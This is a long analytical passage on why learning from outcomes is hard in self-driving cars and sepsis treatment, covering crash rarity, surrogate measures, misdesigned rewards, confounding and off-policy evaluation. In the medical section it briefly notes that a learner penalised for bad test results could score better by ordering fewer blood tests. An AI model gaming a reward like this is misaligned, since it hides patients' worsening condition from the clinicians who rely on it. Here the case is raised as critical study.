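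In the IIHS results, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which an average human driver would have about two such crashes.

IIHS still depends on Waymo for the mileage and on the operators for descriptions of the crashes. Jang's results suggest some caution about those descriptions. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model given the operators' accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. In at least 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the account did not mention it, so an outside reader could easily mistake a serious crash for a minor one.

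Insurance claims are less exposed to this problem, because claimants have their own reasons to report a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were almost as large (86% and 90%) when compared with people driving the newest cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either. But these sources have different weaknesses and all show large reductions, so Waymo's cars very probably crash much less than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

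### Enough to judge a system, too little to train one

Waymo's record shows that outcomes can establish that a driving system is safe, but not that a system could learn to drive from them. An analyst can judge a fleet by estimating its crash rate, and every mile without a crash improves that estimate. Training requires more information, because a developer has to find out which of the system's many behaviors to change, in which situations and in which direction. One serious crash every 90 million miles and the uneventful miles in between provide almost none of that information.

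Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe this problem mathematically. During training, each piece of driving data yields a small adjustment to the system's parameters, and the learner applies the average of these adjustments. Liu and Feng divide the data into normal events and a small fraction ρ of safety-critical ones. For safety, the adjustments from normal events would average out to zero with unlimited data, but they don't cancel exactly in any finite sample, so they add noise and no information.

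Suppose a fraction ρ of driving events are critical. Under a simplifying assumption, averaging over all the data gives an estimate with at least 1/ρ times the variance it would have if the learner ignored the normal events. If one event in a million is critical, a learner that can't tell which events are critical needs at least a million times as much driving to reach the same precision.

The result assumes that critical events produce adjustments about as large as those from normal events. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. It seems much less plausible once a crash carries a heavy penalty, because critical events then produce far larger adjustments than normal ones. This shrinks the factor of a million, but the direction of the result is still right.

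Liu and Feng argue that the training data should include near misses in which the car got out of trouble, as well as crashes, because a system trained only on crashes learns what failed in a dangerous situation but not what would have worked.

Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that automated cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, and they blamed this largely on the rarity of serious errors. Waymo's record since then is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of that claim. Its cars became very good at avoiding serious crashes after having almost none, so they must have learned mostly from something else, such as simulated crashes. Rarity rules out learning directly from serious crashes, so the speed of learning depends on how good the other methods are.

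The problem also gets worse as a system improves. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 1.1 per 100 million, almost exactly the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, so their calculation for deaths also applies to Waymo's serious crashes. Waymo would need about 11 billion miles of road data to show that a new version of its software had 20% fewer serious crashes. Its cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), and at that pace the test would take over 50 years.

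No version of the software would stay on the road for that long. The safety engineer Lorenzo Strigini points out that the mileage argument assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion). Each update weakens that assumption. Waymo handles this by pooling data from all its software versions, which makes sense for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety but can't show which update helped.

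### A bad merge that another driver rescues

Even if serious crashes were common, they would be a poor guide to how well the car was driving. Suppose an automated car joins a motorway 20 metres in front of a van that is travelling 10 metres per second (22 mph) faster. If neither changes speed, the van will hit the car in two seconds. The van's driver is alert and brakes after one second, when the gap has shrunk to 10 metres. To match the car's speed within that distance, the van has to slow down at

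10² / (2 × 10) = 5 metres per second squared

This is hard braking, but an ordinary van can do it. Everyone gets home, and the automated car records a successful trip.

Now suppose that the van's driver glances at a phone and brakes half a second later. The gap has shrunk to 5 metres, so the van would have to slow down at 10 metres per second squared. Most vans can't brake that hard on a dry road, and this one hits the car. The automated car did the same thing in both cases, so only the other driver's behaviour made the difference between a success and a crash.

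If one driver in a thousand reacts too late, there is a 61% chance that a system will make this merge 500 times without a failure. In that case, its data will contain only drivers who made room and merges that got the car onto the motorway a little sooner. If the system learns from those results, it will merge like this more often.

The eventual crash is also easy to misread because the van struck the car from behind, and people usually blame the driver behind. If the developer excludes crashes that were someone else's fault, the system learns nothing from this one, but a developer who includes them all also penalises the system for many rear-end collisions it could not have prevented.

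Those collisions make up a large part of the real data from which Waymo's system could learn. Of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. Jang estimates that in rear-end crashes above a fixed severity, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars struck them, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. Only 15 of Waymo's injury crashes were collisions between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404.

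The evidence suggests that rear-end crashes make up a high share of the total because the cars drive well and only other people's mistakes are left, rather than because the cars brake abruptly or stop in odd places. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS figures, reports that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers.

However, Jang also found that driverless cars were stationary in 65% of the sideswipes they had with vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human drivers. Stopping there may have been the mistake, even if the stationary car looks blameless at the moment of impact. Somebody has to examine the individual crash to find out whether it was.

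### Near misses and hard braking

Instead of relying on crashes, developers can learn from a *surrogate measure*, a frequent, quickly observed event, such as a near miss or hard braking, used in place of a rare or late outcome. One popular measure is *time to collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. In the example above, it was two seconds at the moment of the merge. That would have revealed the mistake immediately, whether or not the van's driver was paying attention, without waiting to see how the trip ended.

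But a surrogate is useful only if it predicts crashes. The crash rate is the rate of surrogate events multiplied by the chance that one of them turns into a crash:

crashes per mile = near misses per mile × crashes per near miss

A developer who halves the number of near misses will halve the number of crashes only if the share of near misses that become crashes stays the same. That share may well change when a computer replaces a human driver. An automated car that reacts faster than people can follow another car at a distance that would be dangerous for a human driver. An automated car could also have fewer near misses than people but handle them worse. So even if near misses predict crashes well for human drivers, this needs to be checked again for each kind of automated driver.

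Waymo's figures allow a rough test of this, with crashes causing any injury as the surrogate for crashes causing a serious one. Human drivers on the same streets would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, 58 of them serious, a ratio of roughly 18 to one. Waymo had 183 injury crashes, three of them serious, a ratio of 61 to one. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones. The test is weak because it relies on three events, and empty cars may explain part of the difference. The surrogate made Waymo look more dangerous than it was, but it could make a different system look safer than it is.

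The same measure can mean different things for automated and human-driven cars. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. Jang's data included 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually the one hit while standing still. Jang attributes this to operators towing any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage. When any tow counted as serious, reversing crashes appeared to make up a share of serious crashes 10.3 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, no reversing crashes were classed as serious.

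Counting hard braking has a similar weakness. In the merge, the van braked hard, so a count of the automated car's own hard braking would have missed the incident. If the automated car had been behind, braking to prevent a crash would have counted against it. Surrogates work best when they measure the danger a car creates for everyone nearby, and a person who understands traffic has to decide what counts as danger.

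### Rewards written by hand

In reinforcement learning, developers often write their judgments about good driving into the reward. They might subtract points for a collision and add points for making progress or staying in the lane. The learner then gets feedback at every moment, not only after a crash.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues assessed the reward functions in 19 research publications. In at least 13, the designers rewarded behaviour they thought would help, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or steering straight, as well as the results they actually wanted. This practice, called *reward shaping*, speeds up learning but can teach the wrong thing. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

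Knox and colleagues then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the second. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate a score, seven gave the crash a higher score, because the points for driving halfway outweighed the penalty for the collision.

The other two failed a stricter test, which asks how often a car could crash before the reward function would rather it stayed parked. Suppose that a parked car scores 0, a completed trip scores 1 and a crash scores −c. Driving is then worth it as long as the car completes more than c trips for each crash. If c is 100 and each trip is ten miles, the reward function approves of a car that crashes about once every 1,000 miles. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate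 for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashing is less of a concern.)

Choosing a bigger penalty would not have been enough. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. To demand that standard on ten-mile trips, the penalty c would have to be about 52,600. A learner that crashed at the human rate would then score 1 on nearly every trip and lose 52,600 points about once in 52,600 trips. Even after that many trips, its average score would be uncertain by about one point per trip, as much as it gets for completing a trip.

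A penalty large enough to discourage dangerous driving is therefore hard to learn from, which is the problem the reward was supposed to solve. A smaller penalty makes learning easier but lets dangerous driving earn a high reward.

Developers have a reasonable argument for choosing small crash penalties. If a system that can't yet drive loses a huge number of points for each crash, it may learn never to move, because staying still does score best, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that a developer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Both suggestions are sensible, but the second doesn't explain how to get that initial policy.

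Knox and colleagues also asked how designers had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, watched how the system drove, adjusted the weights and repeated this until they were satisfied. The researchers worry that a reward tuned this way will suit only the algorithm and conditions the designers tested. Much of the information in these rewards came from the designers' judgments about which driving was wrong, so the tuning was a slow and indirect form of human correction.

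The survey covers research published up to about 2021, so it does not show which rewards Waymo or its competitors use today. But the conflict between a penalty that is large enough and one that a learner can use comes from the rarity of crashes, so it would affect a company in the same way.

### Learning from a single crash

Crash investigators seem to avoid the rarity problem because they can learn a lot from one event. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, works mostly on aircraft. In 2017, for the first time since the start of the jet age, nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the board's investigations as one reason. Airlines would have needed many more crashes to learn the same lessons by comparing crash rates.

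Investigators can do this because they already know a lot about how brakes, tyres and people behave. They can use that knowledge to reconstruct what happened and work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In the merge example, an investigator with the sensor records could calculate that the van had too little time, and would reach the same verdict even if the van had stopped. The crash mainly helps investigators choose which events to examine, and they then judge the process that led to it.

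The death of Joshua Brown in 2016 shows how difficult this can be with a system that learned its behaviour from data. Brown was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, when his car hit a lorry crossing the road in front of him. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the lorry driver. After it emerged that Autopilot had been on, the federal road safety regulator concluded that Brown was also at fault, because he would have seen the lorry if he had been watching. The NTSB then looked at the car as well. The three bodies emphasised different factors, so giving the crash a single label for training would have meant choosing between them.

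The NTSB had plenty of data and, eventually, a Tesla engineer to help interpret it. The board could tell that the car had hit the lorry at 74 mph and that the software had not detected the lorry. But at a meeting in September 2017, about 16 months after the crash, its staff said they could not tell from the data why detection had failed. Without knowing the cause, an engineer can add pictures of similar lorries to the system's training data, but can't be sure that this will fix the fault.

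Outcome bias is a further risk, since investigators always know that the trip ended badly. They could reduce it by examining some near misses in the same way. Near misses are far more common than crashes, but each would still need an expert's time. Investigation can make it possible to learn from a few well-understood crashes instead of a large number, but only because skilled people work out what went wrong, which the outcomes alone don't show.

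## Medicine: the decision changes or hides the outcome

The rarity of bad outcomes is a smaller problem in medicine than in driving. In one large set of American intensive care records, about one in six patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, died in hospital, so a learner has plenty of bad outcomes to study. But doctors act on what they expect to happen, and their decisions change the outcome and sometimes determine whether anyone finds out what it was.

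This can mislead a learner in several ways, and collecting more records of the same kind fixes none of them.

### Kidney stones and confounding

*Confounding* is a distortion that arises when something influences both the action chosen and the result. The standard example comes from a 1986 paper in which British doctors compared two operations for kidney stones, open surgery and a keyhole procedure. They counted an operation as a success if the patient had no stones, or only tiny fragments, three months later.

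| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large stones, but worse overall, because surgeons used it for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Large stones made up 75% of the open operations and only 23% of the keyhole ones.

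A system that learned from these records without knowing the size of the stones would recommend the worse operation for everyone.

If the records include stone size, the correction is simple. Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, use this example to explain it. The learner calculates the success rate separately for each size z, then averages the rates according to how common each size is among all the patients:

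P(success if everyone has operation A) = Σ P(success | A, z) × P(z)

Small stones made up 51% of the total, so open surgery gets 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73%, or about 83%. Keyhole surgery gets 78%. The adjustment almost exactly swaps the two overall figures. (Even this may not be the whole story, because the surgeons did most of the open operations in earlier years.)

The adjustment works only for recorded factors, and doctors and nurses respond to many things that nobody records. *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model may learn to associate family visits with death. If nurses encourage relatives to visit the patients who look most ill, visits will correlate with death without causing it, and banning them would not prevent any deaths.

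### Why asthma looked safe

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler system trained on the same data had learned the alarming rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Rich Caruana and colleagues explained the rule in 2015. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than those without asthma.

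The prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual care. But the hospital needed to know what would happen to an asthma patient it sent home, and its records contained little evidence about that. If the hospital had used the model to decide who should stay, asthma patients could have lost the care that made the prediction accurate. Good treatment had made a dangerous condition look safe, which is a different problem from the kidney stone data, where a good treatment looked bad because it was used on difficult cases.

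The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana's 2015 model shows how much each factor adds to the predicted risk, so a doctor can find the asthma term and change it. This is an improvement, but somebody must already know that asthma is dangerous. The same data also made heart disease look protective, probably for the same reason, and doctors could easily miss a less familiar pattern.

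### Selective labels

A hospital usually learns a patient's true diagnosis only if somebody orders the right test. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known answer.

Suppose 1,000 people have a persistent cough and 30 have lung cancer. Doctors scan the 100 who worry them most and find 20 cancers. If the developer counts everyone without a cancer diagnosis as healthy, the learner is trained on ten wrong labels, all for patients who didn't fit the doctors' idea of cancer, and it will learn to overlook similar patients. If the developer uses only the scanned patients, the labels are right, but the learner gets no information about the other 900.

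The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer found a partial way around this in a study of heart attacks. They trained a model on emergency patients whom doctors had tested, then used it to estimate the risk of untested patients. Many of the untested patients with a high predicted risk went on to suffer serious heart problems or die. The researchers also compared shifts on which staff happened to test more or fewer patients, which works a little like an experiment. They concluded that doctors tested many people who didn't need it and failed to test others who did.

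This approach suits heart attacks because a missed one tends to reveal itself within weeks, whereas a missed tumour may take years.

The problem could get worse if a learner decided which tests to order. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system penalised for bad test results could raise its score by ordering fewer blood tests. A patient's infection could then get worse without any test result showing it.

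### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model sorts 200 intensive care patients into high-risk and low-risk groups of 100 each. With full treatment, 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients would die. Doctors see the predictions, decide that treating the high-risk group is probably futile and withdraw that group's treatment. As a result, 95 of the high-risk patients die instead of 60.

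The model now looks more accurate, although 35 more people have died. In this example, its *AUC*, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.71 to 0.88. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, with ties counting as half. If the developer then retrains the model on the new records, it will predict a 95% chance of death for similar patients, and the doctors will feel even more certain that treatment is futile.

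Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues call such models harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. They proved that a model can harm patients when doctors act on it and still distinguish well between patients who die and patients who survive. They also proved that a model is useless for making decisions if it is well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match the observed ones, both before and after doctors start using it. In the example, the forecast of 60% could stay correct only if the doctors' response did not change how many patients died.

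If the doctors had instead responded to the same forecasts with better treatment and cut deaths in the high-risk group from 60 to 20, the AUC would have fallen to 0.5, no better than guessing. Someone who judged the two hospitals' models by accuracy alone would choose the one that led to 35 extra deaths over the one that prevented 40.

### Epic's sepsis model

A model can also look accurate because its inputs contain a doctor's judgment. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could partly predict sepsis from signs that a doctor was already treating it.

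In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 stays and counted only the scores from before sepsis began. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Wong and colleagues also checked what would have happened if the model had alerted staff whenever the score reached a threshold in Epic's recommended range. It would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the cases it caught, or about one in 38 of all flagged stays.

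Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold would change the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but not the AUC.

A later Michigan study looked at timing more directly. The model seemed accurate when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but much less so when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Epic has since released a version that does not use antibiotic orders.

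### Learning doses from records

Predicting an illness is easier than learning how to treat it, because comparing treatments requires estimating what would have happened to patients had they been treated differently. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known attempt to learn treatment, the AI Clinician. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Both support a failing circulation, and doctors vary widely in how much of each they give.

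The researchers developed the system on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. They described each patient by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, at four-hour intervals for up to 72 hours, which makes at most 18 decisions per patient.

A clustering program grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states. The researchers divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, including no dose, which gave 25 possible actions. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states over the next four hours. They dropped any transition that appeared fewer than five times, to avoid recommending treatments doctors had rarely tried.

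The reward came only at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Patients in Boston counted as having survived if they lived for 90 days, and patients in the other hospitals if they lived until discharge. The discount factor γ was 0.99. The program then found the action with the highest expected reward in each state by repeatedly evaluating a policy and improving it.

On the test data, the researchers estimated the value of the AI policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' policy at 56.9. The AI policy gave less fluid on average than the doctors did and used vasopressors more often, 30% of the time compared with 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to what the AI recommended. Imperial College London announced the results under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, although the paper said the system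 needed clinical trials.

This was a favourable case for learning from outcomes, because death is unambiguous and thousands of patients died. But doctors' decisions still determined which patients appeared in the data. A patient counted as having a suspected infection only if someone had prescribed antibiotics and taken samples for culture, so the data left out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected.

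### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Nobody had treated a patient according to the AI policy, so the 84.5 was an estimate. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. One common method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to records of decisions similar to those the new policy would have made.

Evaluating a new policy from existing records is easy when there is only one decision. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20% of patients, chosen at random, and the new policy would give it to everyone. The evaluator ignores the untreated patients and counts each treated patient five times. With 1,000 records, 200 treated patients stand in for all 1,000, which is a reasonable sample size.

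With a sequence of decisions, the evaluator multiplies the weights together. If π_old is the doctors' policy and π_new is the one to evaluate, a record with T steps gets the weight

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × R over all the records, where R is the result. A common variant divides the sum of w × R by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased.

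The multiplication causes the trouble. Suppose the new policy always recommends one specific action, and doctors choose that action 70% of the time at each step. The share of 20-step records that match the new policy throughout is

0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

or 0.08%. Out of 10,000 patients, about eight match. Each of the eight has a weight of about 1,250, and everyone else has a weight of zero. If one more of the eight had died, the estimated survival rate would have fallen by 12.5 percentage points. Riachi and colleagues describe this as a shrinking effective sample size.

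In reality, more than eight records would match from beginning to end, because agreement at one step makes agreement at the next more likely. But those records tend to come from people who were never very ill, since a policy's choices most often match a doctor's for stable patients who need little treatment.

Because a single mismatch would reduce a record's weight to zero, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened version of the AI policy, which follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and picks one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. This keeps every record in the calculation but helps little, because each mismatch still multiplies the softened policy's part of the weight by about 1/2,400 if the 1% is spread evenly.

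The reported value of 84.5 also looks suspicious. Because of discounting, a survivor with a full 18-step record scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. The median stay was 2.9 days, so many records must have run to nearly the full 72 hours. An average of 84.5 would then mean that hardly anyone died. The same calculation nearly matches the doctors' reported score of 56.9. With full-length records and the actual death rate of 16.4%, they would score 56.6.

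Better doses of two existing treatments are very unlikely to prevent almost all deaths from sepsis. More likely, a few survivors received most of the statistical weight.

Evaluators can instead build a statistical model of how patients respond and simulate the new policy in it. This gives steadier estimates, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. *Doubly robust* methods combine such a model with importance weights. All these methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

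### The argument over the AI Clinician

A bad policy could easily produce the result that was probably most persuasive to a doctor, that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. For example, a policy of never giving vasopressors would match the doctors' decisions 83% of the time in the test data. The patients for whom it always matched would be those whose blood pressure never needed support, and few of them would die. Sicker patients get higher doses, so mortality would rise with the gap between the actual dose and the recommended dose of zero. That pattern would not be a reason for hospitals to stop using vasopressors.

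A similar sepsis system did learn something close to this. Its developers penalised it whenever a patient had a high organ failure score, and it recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severe cases. They blamed the small number of such cases in the data. According to Riachi and colleagues, a group led by Omer Gottesman offered a better explanation, which was that aggressive treatment looked bad because the sickest patients received it, as with the kidney stones. Doctors had treated nearly all the severe cases aggressively, so the data linked aggressive treatment with heavy penalties and included few if any severe cases treated less aggressively.

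The AI Clinician had some protection against this mistake, because its reward depended only on survival and it could recommend only actions that doctors had taken fairly often. But its advantage over the doctors was less stable than it appears from the headline figures. When the researchers estimated the doctors' policy in 500 different ways, the cautious estimate for the AI policy beat the generous estimate for the doctors in only 66.4% of them.

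Jeter (2019) challenged the paper within months in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and the developers published further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). More detail about the method can't settle whether the AI policy is better than usual care. It may be, but these records are poor evidence on that question.

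### Taking the objective from doctors' notes

The field has grown a great deal since then, but the evidence has improved much less. The review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes six stages of evidence, from defining the problem sensibly to monitoring a system after hospitals adopt it. Zhao finds that most work stops at the early stages, with a policy that scores well on old records, and that studies of acute care commonly use only one or two intensive care databases. Zhao still sees value in this work because it can identify promising treatments and rule out policies with little support in the data. However, a high estimated score does not show that a policy improves care.

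Some researchers are now trying to improve the reward. Survival gives very little information about how a patient was treated, since one survivor may leave hospital within a week while another spends months on dialysis. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes its objective from discharge summaries, the accounts doctors write when a patient leaves hospital.

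They had a language model read the summaries and rate each patient's course from 1 (a rapid and possibly preventable death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). The researchers then trained a reward function r on pairs of patients, so that the one with the better rating would get the higher total. In its basic form, the method sets the probability of preferring patient i to patient j as

1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

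where R is the sum of r over all the patient's four-hour steps. This turns one rating per patient into feedback for every step. The method also gives more weight to pairs with very different ratings and to summaries that say more about sepsis treatment.

The ratings seem reliable. On 150 summaries, the language model agreed with three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.910 and 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers trained a policy on 80% of 25,370 intensive care stays, then checked how patients in the other 20% fared when their doctors departed from it. Greater disagreement with the policy was associated with higher mortality, about as strongly as for a policy trained on survival alone. Greater disagreement was also associated with fewer days free of organ support, more strongly than for the other policies. The same pattern appeared,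 but more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

Tan and colleagues say that these are associations, not causal effects. They adjusted for age, organ failure and other measures of illness, and a policy that chose doses at random did not show the same pattern. Both checks are useful, but a policy of always giving low doses would be a harder test than a random one, for the reason the vasopressor example showed.

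Some of the other evidence is partly circular. Tan and colleagues found that patients received more drugs and fluids when their doctors departed from the policy, and took this as a sign that the policy is efficient. But any policy that recommends low doses will disagree most with doctors who give high ones.

The summaries also have a weakness as a source of judgments about treatment. Doctors write them after they know how the patient did, when outcome bias is strongest, and the rating scale puts every death below every survival. The reward is therefore a more detailed outcome signal. It could help a learner distinguish good recoveries from poor ones, but nobody judged whether the dose at each four-hour step was right given what the doctor knew at the time.

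*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) still uses the older way of judging policies. Its new method agreed with the doctors' last few decisions 86.4% of the time, compared with 75% for an existing method. Agreement is reassuring, but it can't show that a policy is better than the doctors. The study's evidence of improvement is the value that the policy's own model assigns to its choices.

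### Putting a limit on hidden confounding

Researchers who work with records can't rule out hidden confounding, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result, which is a good reply to some of these criticisms.

A large effect can be convincing without an experiment, and smoking is the classic example. In the 1950s, some statisticians suggested that a hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference. Nobody could name a trait that met this condition.

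The same argument is harder to make for a sequence of decisions, as in this example adapted from *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019). Suppose half of all patients are robust and survive, the other half are frail and die, and treatment makes no difference to either group. Doctors can see who is frail but don't record it. At each step they treat robust patients with probability 2/3 and frail patients with probability 1/3.

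If every patient were always treated, 50% would survive. With one decision, two-thirds of the treated patients are robust, so the survival rate estimated from the records is 67%. With ten decisions, a robust patient is 2¹⁰ times as likely as a frail one to have been treated every time, so 99.9% of the patients who were always treated survive. Importance weighting would therefore make a useless treatment appear to save nearly everyone, even with unlimited data.

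Namkoong and colleagues measure the strength of hidden confounding by a number Γ, the largest amount by which the unrecorded factor can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another. In the example, the odds of treatment are 2 for robust patients and 1/2 for frail ones, so Γ is 4. For a chosen Γ, their method calculates the worst value the policy could have, given the records. If the policy still beats the alternative at that value, the conclusion holds for confounding up to that level.

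These limits are informative mainly when hidden factors affect only one decision. The researchers think this is plausible for the first dose of antibiotics, which doctors may choose partly on impressions they don't record, before following standard protocols. In a simulation of sepsis with a true Γ of 5, the method could show that giving antibiotics at the start was better as long as the assumed Γ was below 5.6, while a cruder method could show this only up to 1.75. But even in favourable simulations, estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps, because too few records resembled the new policy.

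Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, proved that the accuracy of estimating a treatment policy's value from past records depends on whether the hidden factor changes over time. If it changes afresh at each step, the error can grow in proportion to the number of decisions, even with infinite data, and the best anyone can do is calculate limits on the policy's value. If it stays the same throughout a patient's stay, as an unrecorded genetic condition would, accurate estimates are sometimes possible because the whole sequence of events can reveal which kind of patient it was.

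Sensitivity analysis is therefore most useful for large effects and short sequences. It is less useful for sepsis dosing, where doctors adjust doses every four hours for three days and the effects are not large. Someone also has to choose a realistic Γ, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions.

### What randomised trials restore

In a randomised trial, chance determines which treatment each patient gets. Severity, a nurse's impression and other unrecorded factors can't influence the choice, so on average the groups differ only in their treatment. If their outcomes differ by more than luck can explain, the treatment caused the difference. The same difference in ordinary records would be very hard to interpret, because those factors could have influenced who got which treatment.

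Randomisation can address the other problems too. Testing a random sample of patients shows how many cases doctors miss among people they would not normally test. Showing a model's forecasts to a random half of doctors shows whether the forecasts help or harm patients, regardless of how the AUC changes. Trial records are also better for later learning because the evaluator knows the exact probability of assigning each treatment.

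A trial would need about 5,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in sepsis deaths from 16.4% to 14.4%, by the formula used earlier for small effects. It would show whether the whole policy works, but not which of its recommendations for 750 states are right. Each new version of the policy would need more evidence, and the wait for outcomes limits the number of rounds of learning.

CLOVERS, an American trial reported in 2023, tested a broad version of the AI Clinician's advice. It randomly assigned 1,563 sepsis patients to receive either less fluid with earlier vasopressors or more fluid. Within 90 days, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home. The uncertainty ranged from a reduction in deaths of 4.4 percentage points to an increase of 2.6. The trial showed no sign of the enormous gain implied by the estimate from records, and it had too few patients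 to settle whether there was a small one. The result doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which adjusts doses to the individual patient.

Doctors have tested a few learned policies prospectively, meaning on new patients instead of old records. Zhao's review cites a 2014 study in which a reinforcement learning system controlled an anaesthetic in volunteers. In 2023, researchers in China reported a trial of a learned insulin policy in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, but the trial had no comparison group, so usual hospital care might have achieved the same.

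Zhao also describes HeartSteps, a project that sends people suggestions to be more active. Its developers used *micro-randomised trials*, which randomise whether a person gets a message at each of many moments, so one participant can supply hundreds of small experiments. This works because an unwanted message does little harm and a phone can count the steps that follow. These step counts don't show whether a few more steps lead to better health years later.

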